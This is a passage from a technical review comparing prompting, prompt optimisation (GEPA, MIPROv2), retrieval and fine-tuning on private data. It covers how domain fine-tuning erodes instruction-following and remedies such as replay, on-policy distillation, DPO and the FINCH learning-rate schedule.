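None of these studies trains one model on paraphrases and another on changed instructions, then tests both models on both kinds of variety. Wei and colleagues did not test changed instructions, and Mu and colleagues did not test paraphrases. SELF-GUIDE, which trains a model on task data it generates itself, comes closer. Choi summarises its results as better instruction-following and less sensitivity to prompt formatting.

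Martin and Roger ran both tests, but their remedy was general instruction data, not varied prompts for the task. Li and colleagues report the most encouraging result. After training on paraphrases, their robot model could handle reworded instructions and still relied on the instruction. Its training set contained several different tasks as well as many wordings, so the model would have performed poorly in training if it had ignored the instruction. A text model could learn to do both if its developer reworded the prompt throughout the training set and, in some examples, changed what the prompt asks for and the answer to match. How many such examples it would need is unknown.

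## What can fine-tuning on private data achieve that a better prompt cannot?

Fine-tuning can teach a model a skill it lacks, and it can make a small model match a much larger one on a single task. A good prompt can provide most of the other benefits, because it can describe the task, show worked examples and supply any fact that fits in the model's context (the text it can read at one time). When researchers test both methods with the same model and examples, the results are usually close. Several studies that report a large advantage for one method also tested the two methods on different models.

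### What each remedy changes

A model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ with probability $p_\theta(y \mid s, x)$, where $x$ is the user's request and $s$ is the prompt around it. Rewriting the prompt changes $s$. Retrieval also changes $s$, by adding documents relevant to each request. Fine-tuning changes $\theta$, which changes what the model does by default.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, worked out what changing $s$ alone can achieve. A model pretrained on many kinds of text has to infer from the prompt which kind it is continuing. An ideal predictor does this with Bayes's rule:

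$$P(\tau \mid s) \propto P(s \mid \tau)\,P(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a task, $P(\tau)$ is how common it was in pretraining, and $P(s \mid \tau)$ is how well the prompt $s$ fits it. A long enough prompt can make a rare task almost certain. But if $P(\tau)$ is zero, the product is zero whatever the prompt contains.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with coin flips. Suppose a predictor has learned from coins of every possible bias. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, it gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$. A prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails is enough to make it predict a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. The prediction becomes 21/102, or 0.21, and ten heads in a row afterwards raise it only to 31/112, or 0.28.

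Suppose half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time and half from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. A good predictor should start at 0.5 and move towards 0.2 or 0.8 as the flips reveal the coin. No prompt of heads and tails achieves this. A long balanced prompt keeps the prediction near 0.5, and an unbalanced one favours a single coin from the start. With no prompt, ten heads in a row raise the prediction to 11/12 (about 0.92), which is higher than either coin justifies. Fine-tuning the weights can solve this problem, but even soft prompts, which replace the tokens with freely tuned vectors, could not solve it optimally.

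The theory describes ideal predictors, and the experiments used tiny networks. As Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to say what counts as a new task for a model trained on much of the internet. A prompt may be able to produce an unfamiliar combination of familiar habits. Loos and Eberle found that skills, unlike conventions, mostly stayed in the fine-tuned weights, which supports this possibility.

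### The same examples in the prompt or in the weights

The cleanest way to compare prompting with fine-tuning is to give one model the same examples both ways. Skianis and Likas (2026) did this in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, using a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and six simple tasks. For each task, they either put 16 solved examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them and tested it without examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

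| Use of the 16 examples | Average of six tasks | Capital cities | English to French | Doubling a number | Adding 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 89.3 | 97.0 | 86.8 | 80.6 | 83.9 |
| LoRA | 87.9 | 88.0 | 75.2 | 99.1 | 81.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.5 | 88.6 | 79.3 | 99.8 | 67.4 |

The averages are close, but the results for individual tasks partly fit the theory. The model had already learned capitals and French words, and examples in the prompt elicited them better than training did. Doubling is a procedure that this small model carried out unreliably, and training made it nearly perfect. Adding 7 doesn't fit the theory, because neither kind of training beat the prompt, and the results of full fine-tuning varied widely between runs.

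Prompting also handled a change of format better. When Skianis and Likas reworded the test as questions and answers, the model with examples in its prompt still scored 89 per cent, while a version fine-tuned with a very small update fell to 48 per cent. The fine-tuned version had come to depend on the format of its sixteen training examples.

Adding more examples to the prompt soon stops helping on such tasks. Going from 8 to 16 examples raised accuracy by 4.1 points, but going from 16 to 32 raised it by only 0.4. Studies disagree about what happens with hundreds or thousands of examples. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in the prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000. Performance dropped sharply with more than 900 examples in the prompt, while fine-tuning kept improving with more data.

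*Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (2025) found no such advantage for fine-tuning. On one question-classification dataset, an efficient method for processing long prompts reached 0.88 accuracy with about 90,000 tokens of examples. Fine-tuning reached 0.83 with the same amount of data and 0.89 with the full dataset. Across datasets of 5,000 to 20,000 examples, fine-tuning on every example did not substantially beat the best long prompt. The two studies used different tasks, and classifying short questions may suit long prompts especially well. A company with thousands of examples has reason to try both fine-tuning and long prompts, but one with a few dozen should start with the prompt.

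### Automatic prompt search against training

A hand-written prompt is a weak opponent for a model trained on thousands of examples. A fairer test also uses the examples to improve the prompt, and several programs now do this automatically. The best known is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built around a repeated cycle:

1. Run the current prompt on a few training examples and record the outputs, the scores and any comments from the grader, such as a compiler's error message.
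2. Have a language model read this record, diagnose the mistakes and rewrite the prompt.
3. Keep the new prompt if it scores better on the same examples, and then score it on a separate validation set.
4. Pick the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one validation example, favouring those that lead on many.

The last step keeps the search from only refining one prompt that did well early. On four tasks, always revising the top prompt gained 6.1 points on average, compared with 12.4 for GEPA's rule.

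Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with RL on Qwen3 8B. RL used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100. The table shows the scores.

| Task | Original prompt | RL | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
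| IFBench (instruction-following) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat RL by the most on the two tasks that involve repeated searches. One HotpotQA prompt was originally a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA replaced it with instructions to use the second search to find documents the first had missed. The model trained with RL had to learn this by trial and error, so part of GEPA's lead came from adding information the original prompt lacked. On AIME, where the model needs mathematical skill more than an explanation of the task, RL improved the score more than twice as much as GEPA did.

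GEPA's gains also depend on the model. In *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026), GEPA did not produce the best prompt for any of the seven small models, while prompts with worked examples were best for four. Mistral 7B scored 90.9 with worked examples and 82.9 with GEPA.

Evidence conflicts on whether an optimised prompt still works well on a different model. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues optimised on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points. But in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a prompt optimised on DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than a hand-written one on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on GLM 5 in algebra. That study's scores move in steps of nearly 3 points, which suggests about 36 questions per test, so the differences come from a few answers. Changing models will still probably require optimising the prompt again.

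Prompt search and training also work together. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) compares MIPROv2, an older optimiser that writes instructions and selects worked examples, with RL using LoRA. It also tests RL on top of the optimised prompts. The table averages the scores for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Original prompt | Optimised prompt | RL | Optimised prompt, then RL |
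|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types | 61.5 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| Getting outside help without leaking private details | 77.3 | 81.0 | 83.6 | 83.8 |
| Finding evidence in four rounds of search | 60.1 | 66.4 | 65.6 | 69.9 |
| Average | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

On average, the optimised prompt achieved about three-quarters of the gain from RL. It took 1.4 hours on one graphics processor, while RL took 18.7 hours on two. Ziems and colleagues suggest that combining the two works because RL can learn only when some attempts succeed, and a better prompt makes more of them succeed. But Qwen scored higher on the privacy task with RL alone (83.3) than with both (81.1), although scores there varied by several points between runs.

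Databricks' *Building State-of-the-Art Enterprise Agents 90x Cheaper with Automated Prompt Optimization* directly compares SFT with the prompt optimiser GEPA, using GPT-4.1 to extract structured records from business documents. SFT raised the score by 1.9 points, GEPA by 2.1 and GEPA on top of SFT by 4.8. Databricks sells prompt optimisation and helped develop GEPA, and it gives no margins of error, so GEPA's 0.2-point lead over SFT should count as a tie. The combined gain is at least the sum of the separate ones, which suggests that SFT and GEPA corrected different mistakes. *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (Bo, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same idea with MetaTuner, which learns prompts and weight changes together.

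These tests ask how best to use scored examples of a task. A company whose model doesn't know its products has a different problem.

### Missing facts

A model can use the facts in a manual only if they are in its prompt or its weights. *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (Yasuno, 2026) compares these two options on Japan's technical standards for rivers, dams and erosion control. Another language model graded the answers to 100 questions from 0 to 3.

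| System | Average grade | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20-billion-parameter model, no added material | 2.29 | 42.2 seconds |
| The same model with retrieval | 2.62 | – |
| 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 715 questions and answers | 2.92 | 14.2 seconds |

Retrieval raised the score by 0.33 with the same model, so that comparison is clear. Fine-tuning's lead is harder to interpret because the 8B and 20B models come from different lines of development, and Yasuno did not test the 8B model without fine-tuning. The smaller model might have scored above 2.29 before it was fine-tuned.

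Retrieval was also limited to 2,000 characters from a hand-built graph of 200 entries and the relations between them, rather than the full text of the standards. The 20B model wrote the 715 answers used to train the 8B model, each time with one relation from the graph in its prompt, so it could evidently write such answers when given the right fact. Better retrieval might therefore have closed much of the gap.

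The grading is a further weakness. In Yasuno's formal definition, the grading model receives the question and the answer but no reference answer, and the top grade rewards correct citations of standards and chapters. A model trained on answers with such citations would learn to cite in that style, and a grading model without access to the standards could miss a wrong chapter number. The study shows that training on a few hundred questions can produce answers that a grading model rates highly, but it is weak evidence that weights hold facts better than a prompt does.

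A prompt can hold a lot of specialist knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write low-level programs for a new type of AMD chip. The programs used 4 per cent of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average, and retrieval from technical manuals raised this to 16 per cent. GEPA then looked up passages in the manuals whenever a program failed and wrote the lessons into the prompt. With one such prompt, the programs reached 27 per cent without retrieval. The prompt was scored on the same tasks GEPA used to develop it, so it might do less well on new ones.

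The strongest reason to keep facts out of a model's weights is that facts change. *Modeling User-System Behavior for Training-free Building of Private Domain Conversational Agents* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants at Samsung that operate internal software tools. A model fine-tuned on last quarter's tools may call them wrongly after an update, and new training data would always lag behind. The system therefore uses separate instances of one untuned model for three roles: routing requests, reading the tools' documentation and calling them, and handling general conversation. When a tool changes, someone edits its documentation. This maintenance argument would hold even if a freshly tuned model were somewhat more accurate.

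### Missing skill

Fine-tuning is easier to justify when the model has all the information it needs but uses it badly. In *When Rubrics Change*, Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to grade students' essays for critical thinking. Each prompt contained the essay and a rubric (a description of what to grade). The test rubrics had not appeared in training, so the model had to follow a changed instruction. The training data contained several rubrics, which is needed to keep a model from depending on one fixed prompt.

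| Model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.353 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best fine-tuned version | 0.433 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompt only | 0.410 |
| GPT-5, prompt only | 0.450 |

The first two rows compare the same model with and without training. Training raised macro F1 substantially, but accuracy rose only from 0.372 to 0.399. Macro F1 gives every grade equal weight, so the model probably improved mainly by assigning grades it had underused before.

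Llama still scored below GPT-5-mini after ordinary fine-tuning. Only the best versions matched GPT-5-mini, and the highest-scoring one had been trained on human grades for the test essays under other rubrics. The best version trained without any grades for those essays scored 0.403, helped by training to identify general traits such as how well the evidence supports the claim. No version matched GPT-5, so buying access to a stronger model was at least as effective as training a weaker one.

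On a similar task, prompting a large model worked much better than fine-tuning small ones. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026) had models judge empathy, communication and other soft skills in 1,001 interview answers from applicants to healthcare courses. They measured agreement with human assessors on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, with larger errors counting for more. The large prompted model reached 0.62 and the fine-tuned small models about 0.32.

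This gap reflects both model size and method. The fine-tuned models were Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller text classifier, while the prompt experiments included a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. But good prompting clearly contributed. On one interview question, agreement rose from 0.215 with no examples to 0.363 with one weak, one average and one strong answer in the prompt. It reached 0.533 when one model call cleaned up the transcript and nine others each assessed a single criterion. With four or more examples, agreement fell because the model's scores shifted towards the score of the last example.

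Huynh and colleagues blame the failure of fine-tuning on the rubric, which described broad qualities that looked different in each interview scenario. The essay benchmarks on which their training method had succeeded gave detailed criteria for each question. If they are right, labels help less when they reflect a judgement that the small model can't already make.

Fine-tuning can help a model learn skills with firm rules, such as those in chemistry. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM* (Malikussaid and Nuha, 2025) tested an untuned 8B model on 100 chemical tasks and found that it proposed impossible structures, such as carbon atoms with five bonds, in 42 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning on molecules and reactions made valid structures much more common. The models learned correct notation more readily than realistic ways to make a molecule. They also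 kept making mistakes about molecules' three-dimensional arrangement and sometimes invented references.

When Malikussaid and Nuha call their methods complementary, they mean a reasoning model and domain fine-tuning, not prompting and fine-tuning. For prompting, they cite their earlier system, VALID-Mol, which raised the share of valid outputs from 3 to 83 per cent by refining prompts and checking the results with software. That system already used an early version of their fine-tuned model, so the improvement doesn't show the effect of prompting alone.

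### When fine-tuning comes too late

Fine-tuning on private data introduces it only in the last stage of training. If the domain is very unlike the web text that makes up most pretraining data, it can be better to mix the domain data into pretraining too, then fine-tune on it as usual.

Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model is pretrained on 200 billion tokens of general text, with 300 million tokens of domain text (about two thousand long books) repeated dozens of times to make up a few per cent of the mix. After fine-tuning, its loss on unseen domain text is 2.0 per cent lower for music notation, 1.5 per cent lower for mathematical proofs and 0.8 per cent lower for chemistry than if the domain text had been used only in fine-tuning. For music, the early mix reaches the same loss with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. For proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model beats a 3-billion-parameter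 model trained on proofs only in fine-tuning. For chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text, early mixing closes less than a quarter of the gap between the two model sizes.

The reason seems to be overfitting. Fine-tuning uses only domain text, and after about five passes the model starts to memorise the documents, so its loss on unseen ones rises. Pretraining mixes domain documents with general text, and the model can train on them far more times before it overfits. A model pretrained this way also starts fine-tuning closer to the domain, so its weights need to change less and it forgets less general knowledge.

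Smaller collections can't be repeated as often without overfitting. A collection of 30 million tokens is better added during the last tenth of pretraining, and with 3 million the model overfits even then. Pretraining a small model costs more than fine-tuning one three times its size, and the savings from running the smaller model cover the difference only after about a trillion tokens of use. Pretraining on private data therefore suits model developers and very heavy users with large, unusual collections. Most companies have reason to prefer a base model whose pretraining already included material like theirs.

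### House style and output form

None of these comparisons measures house style directly. The theory and the experiments with a few examples both suggest starting with the prompt, since a company's tone usually combines habits the model already has. Training makes more sense when a company has many approved examples but nobody can state the rules they follow, or when the rules take up too much of the prompt.

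Prompting is even more clearly the better way to control output format. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent. The new prompt required only the boxed answer after the reasoning, and exact values instead of decimals. Answers that had been close to the required form now matched the answer key, and average output fell from 1,104 to 727 tokens. A company would have spent much more to teach the model these few conventions by fine-tuning.

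The same sensitivity can also make a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME. Adding a few irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut the score from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because the model ended its replies with "final answer" instead of a number. If a model still makes mistakes in the form of its output after clear instructions, as with chemical notation, and software can't enforce the rules, fine-tuning is worth considering.

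### Cost per call

A long prompt adds to the cost of every request. Fine-tuning puts the instructions in the model's weights instead, but using a smaller model usually saves more money. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) tested models of different sizes on judging whether a request to a chatbot is safe. Two models with 400 million parameters were no better than chance before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 29,095 examples, different versions of them scored between 78.0 and 84.6 per cent. A Ministral model about twenty times larger scored between 76.8 and 78.9 per cent with a prompt and no fine-tuning.

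The small models lost this advantage on other data. On a collection of attempts to trick chatbots into harmful answers, they scored 54.5 to 69.6 per cent, while the large model scored 73.2 to 77.9. The large model wrongly flagged at most 2.6 per cent of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The small models wrongly flagged 27 to 66 per cent, which would make them unusable wherever such requests are common.

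## How much instruction-following does domain fine-tuning cost, and how can it be preserved?

The measured loss from domain fine-tuning ranges from nothing to almost half of a model's IFEval score. The biggest loss came from training a chat model on a firm's internal documents, which is also the experiment closest to a company's own situation. A second round of training, with the original model as teacher, restored nearly all of the lost instruction-following and kept most of the new knowledge. Other experiments produced small losses or gains, depending on the learning rate, the training data, the length of training and the model.

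Researchers call this kind of damage catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on new data.

### An assistant trained on company documents

In *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines describes an experiment to build an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still behaved like a good chat model. It started from Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, so fine-tuning could weaken that ability. Thinking Machines tested the model's knowledge with questions about the documents and its instruction-following with IFEval.

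| Training | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The same mix, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on the documents alone raised the knowledge score by 25 points and lowered the instruction-following score by 40. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, the base version of the same model scores 54.8 per cent on IFEval. The two tests may score IFEval differently, but training on the documents seems to have removed all the benefit of Alibaba's chat training.

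Thinking Machines found that the damage extended beyond text resembling the documents to the model's answers to questions. The company suggests that RL, which had taught Qwen3-8B much of its behaviour, changes only small parts of a network, and that later training on a lot of data easily disturbs them. It took this idea from earlier research and did not test it here.

### Why replay and LoRA fell short

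The usual way to preserve instruction-following is replay, which mixes general or earlier training data into the new data. Alibaba has not released Qwen3's pretraining data, so Thinking Machines made a substitute by taking prompts from Tülu 3, a public instruction collection, and having Qwen3-8B, the model being fine-tuned, answer them. Training on these answers reinforces the model's existing behavior. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved less of it, so using the model's own answers mattered more than using a stronger model's.

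Using 30 per cent chat data reduced the drop in IFEval score from 40 points to 6, but lowered the knowledge score by 7 points. That is a good trade-off, though no mix preserved the original IFEval score of 85 per cent. In every mix, the IFEval score fell during training, then levelled off and recovered a little as the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) declined towards zero.

Even training on chat data alone lowered the IFEval score, which is surprising because the model wrote all the answers itself. Thinking Machines confirmed this by training Qwen3-32B on its own unedited answers. The model's IFEval score fell at every learning rate high enough to be practical.

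Its tentative explanation is that a batch is a small sample, so it can misrepresent the model's own output probabilities. Suppose a model is equally likely to open an answer with "Yes" or "No", but a batch happens to contain three "Yes" answers and one "No". Training on that batch makes the model more likely to say "Yes", even though the model generated the data. After many such updates, the stored answers no longer match what the model would write. The model then gets into situations that the stored answers don't cover, so it has no examples of how to continue.

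The LoRA model, the other candidate, learned less about the documents and still lost instruction-following. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) found a similar trade-off in models fine-tuned on legal material. The higher the LoRA rank (the number of columns in its matrix $B$), the more law the models learned and the more of their general abilities they lost. Merging, which blends the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, produced the same trade-off.

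This may be because LoRA's addition $BA$ acts on every input that passes through the weight matrix, including inputs unrelated to the new domain. LoRA restricts the form of the change, but the loss still contains no term for following instructions.

### Learning from the original model

On-policy distillation adds such a term. A student model writes answers, and a teacher model scores each token. Here the student was the model trained on the 70–30 mix, and the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B. The procedure repeats four steps:

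1. Give the student general requests from Tülu 3, which have no connection with the company's documents.
2. Let the student write its own answers.
3. Run the teacher over those answers to find the probability it would have given to each token at that point. The teacher writes nothing, so this takes a single pass.
4. Make a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

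The training reduces a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the next token after the text $x_{1..t}$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x_{1..t})\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x_{1..t})}{\pi_T(v \mid x_{1..t})}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student's probability, $\pi_T$ is the teacher's, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models agree. It is "reverse" because it averages over the student's choices, while SFT averages over the choices in the training answers.

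Suppose the prompt says "Answer in one sentence" and the student has just finished its first sentence. The next token can either end the answer or begin a second sentence. The teacher gives these options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The student, after weeks of company documents, gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is

$$0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.9} + 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.1} = -0.33 + 1.36 = 1.03$$

In practice the program scores only the token that the student writes. If the student starts a second sentence, that token receives a reward of $-\ln(0.7/0.1) = -1.95$. If it stops, the reward is $-\ln(0.3/0.9) = +1.10$. Both outcomes push the student towards stopping.

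Training on a stored one-sentence answer would also teach the student to stop after one sentence, but not what to do if it had already begun a second. On-policy distillation covers that case because it trains on the student's own text, including its mistakes.

RL does this too, but its single score for a whole answer doesn't show where the answer went wrong. Distillation needs much less compute because it scores every token. Thinking Machines cites Alibaba's figures for mathematics, where distillation took 1,800 hours of processor time and RL took 17,920, and the distilled model scored higher.

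In the company experiment, distillation raised IFEval from 79 to 83 per cent. IFEval has about 500 prompts, so the remaining 2-point gap to the original model could be chance. The score on questions about the company's documents also rose, from 36 to 41 per cent, although neither the teacher nor the prompts contained any company information. Thinking Machines describes this as positive transfer from chat ability to knowledge. The model had probably learned more from the documents than it could express until distillation restored its ability to answer questions properly.

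Distillation of this kind can't replace training on the documents, because the original model lacks the information in them and reverse KL selects among tokens to which the student already gives some probability. Thinking Machines proposes alternating between the two, training on new documents and then distilling again, but it reports only one round.

The experiment covers one model and one collection of documents, and its results are given without margins of error. Thinking Machines also offers a training service that runs this method. The method needs the teacher's probability for each token, which anyone can compute for an open-weight model, but a hosted service may not provide it.

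### The format of the documents

Developers who fine-tune a chat model on manuals or reports must decide whether to put the text inside the chat template, since it isn't a conversation. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) faced this choice in *The Future of Facts*, when they taught eight chat models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. Each of the 150 facts appeared in ten differently worded sentences.

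They first trained on the plain sentences without a chat template, which "strongly degraded" the models' instruction-following. They then wrapped each sentence as a user message and left the assistant's turn unused, whereas ordinary chat training masks the user's tokens and trains on the assistant's. With this format, the models learned most of the facts, still put their answers in the required tags, and answered control questions on real diseases and medicines about as well as before. A third format, with a question in the user's turn and the sentence as the assistant's reply, did not give strong results.

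Davidson and colleagues do not say how large the damage was or why the template helped. One plausible reason is that training on plain text teaches the model to continue documents in any context, while putting the text in a user message ties it to the user's turn and leaves the model's behaviour in the assistant's turn unchanged. This would fit Loos and Eberle's finding that fine-tuned behaviour can become tied to a template's fixed tokens.

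Davidson and colleagues also searched for learning rates and batch sizes that left other behaviour intact, so the template was not the only protection. But trying the template takes almost no extra work. Thinking Machines describes its documents as raw and reports no run with them inside the template, so a format mismatch could explain part of its 40-point loss.

The experiment also shows a risk of repeated training. When Davidson and colleagues continued training on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, though they could often still recognise a correct answer. After training on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one when asked about it. A company that trains its model on new manuals every quarter should retest it on the old material as well as on IFEval.

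### How general is the damage?

CapTrack provides the broadest evidence that fine-tuning causes harm. Thede and colleagues fine-tuned seven chat models from three families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on 60,000 examples, half general and half legal or medical. They then compared each model with its original version on a large set of tests. The table shows the average change after SFT on the legal mixture, as a percentage of the original score.

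| Behaviour | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | −13.5 | −2.1 | −2.9 |
| How much of the relevant information an answer covers | −14.1 | −0.9 | −18.5 |
| Length of answers | −35.8 | −3.4 | −39.3 |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3 | −6.9 | −46.5 |

A Llama model that scored 80 on instruction-following before fine-tuning would fall to about 69. The models still mostly followed simple constraints on punctuation or capital letters. Llama's score also fell by 16.6 per cent on conversations that require it to remember earlier commitments, and Gemma's fell by 10.2 per cent.

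Shorter answers may be an improvement for some companies, and the training data presumably contained them. But a developer should know about such changes before users do, and IFEval doesn't reveal them. After legal training, the largest Qwen model gained 0.7 per cent on IFEval but lost 16.4 per cent on tests in other languages.

The legal content wasn't the main cause. When Thede and colleagues trained on the same amount of general Tülu 3 data instead, the losses were no smaller overall, and instruction-following was slightly worse. This fits Thinking Machines' finding about replay, since general data written by other models or people pulls the model away from its own way of answering, even when it's added as protection.

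A further stage of DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced Llama's decline in instruction-following from 13.5 to 1.7 per cent. DPO used alone on the original models also did less damage than SFT. Under matched training conditions, the average decline across all abilities was about 2.7 per cent for DPO and 12.7 per cent for SFT. A company with only raw documents can't simply switch to DPO, but it could add a DPO stage afterwards to repair the damage.

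*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) takes the opposing view and recommends a small fixed learning rate. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this advice by teaching models facts about invented authors. With the small rate, a Qwen model's IFEval score rose slightly, whereas ordinary SFT lowered it by 9 points. But the model's accuracy on the new facts improved only about two-fifths as much as with ordinary SFT. A Llama model lost 6 points on IFEval instead of 22, and its accuracy on the new facts improved a little over half as much.

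A low learning rate therefore protects a model, and it may be enough when the domain is close to what the model already knows. It is less suitable when the goal is to teach unfamiliar facts, though Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts at rates of only 2 to 7 millionths, using small batches and repeated passes over the data. How much a model can learn at a low rate probably depends on how often it sees each fact.

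The other evidence against general damage comes from *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), which described a "dip and recovery" in models trained on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. The IFEval score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was below its starting point after one pass over the data, but above it after eight. A developer who stopped after one pass would have concluded that training on mathematics harms instruction-following.

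The outcome depended heavily on who wrote the solutions. The table shows final IFEval scores (%) for models trained on the same questions with different solutions.

| Training answers | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 8B | InternLM2.5 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.2 | 54.8 | 51.1 |
| Correct model-written solutions with long reasoning | 68.9 | 56.6 | 46.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 71.7 | 63.7 | 52.6 |
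| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 52.8 | 37.8 | 39.1 |

Every model lost at least 11 points when fine-tuned on the human-written solutions, which were often short and skipped steps. Every model gained when fine-tuned on tidy solutions without long reasoning, written by the chat model Qwen3-32B. The base models may have picked up some of its chat habits along with the mathematics.

All the models in the table were base models, with no chat training to lose, so these gains contradict the losses in company fine-tuning less directly than they seem to. A rise from 55 to 57 per cent in a base model doesn't show that a chat model would keep its 85. In Thinking Machines' experiment, the score also recovered a little late in training but never returned to its original level. Longer training is therefore reasonable to try with a base model but a poor way to protect a chat model. Too much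 training can also make a model worse. At a high learning rate that never declined, sixteen passes over the mathematics data lowered the Qwen model's performance on most tests, including mathematics.

Stronger models learned more that carried over to other tasks. On the mathematics data, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version gained little or got worse on every test. However, Thede and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's size and how much of its existing ability it lost. The model family mattered more. In their summary, they describe instruction-following as a weak point of the Qwen models, which seems inconsistent with Qwen losing the least instruction-following ability of the three after SFT.

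A company can't use these results to predict how much instruction-following its own model will lose. The most worrying combination is fine-tuning a chat model at a high learning rate, without a chat template, on text unlike the model's own output. A company that feeds its manuals to a standard training script may be doing all of this.

### Slowing down on unfamiliar text

Prashant and colleagues developed a method called FINCH, which adjusts the learning rate during training. It rests on a limit to how much one training step can damage old abilities:

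$$\Delta_i \le C_1\,\eta_i \sqrt{L_i} + C_2\,\eta_i^2 L_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the rise in the model's loss on old tasks at step $i$, $\eta_i$ is the learning rate, $L_i$ is the training loss on the current batch, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. A step can change old abilities only as far as it moves the weights, and that distance is the learning rate times the size of the gradient. The gradient can't exceed a constant times $\sqrt{L_i}$. A batch full of names and facts that the model finds very improbable has a high loss, so it can do the most harm.

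FINCH keeps the main term constant by setting

$$\eta_i = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{L_i}}$$

where $\kappa$ is a number the developer chooses. At a loss of 4 the learning rate is $\kappa/2$, and at a loss of 0.25 it is $2\kappa$. The rate thus quadruples as the model learns the material. Standard schedules do nearly the reverse, with the highest rate soon after the start, when the loss is also high. In practice FINCH uses a running average of the loss and puts a ceiling on the rate.

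The table shows results for the facts about invented authors. Accuracy is in per cent, and the IFEval columns show the change in points.

| Method | Qwen3 4B: new facts | Qwen3 4B: IFEval | Llama 3 8B: new facts | Llama 3 8B: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | – | 52.8 | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5 | −9.4 | 83.3 | −21.7 |
| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8 | +3.1 | 69.5 | −6.2 |
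| LoRA | 82.3 | −9.1 | 82.0 | −15.7 |
| Penalty for moving away from the original weights | 83.5 | −1.9 | 82.8 | −11.8 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.5 | 84.3 | 0.0 |

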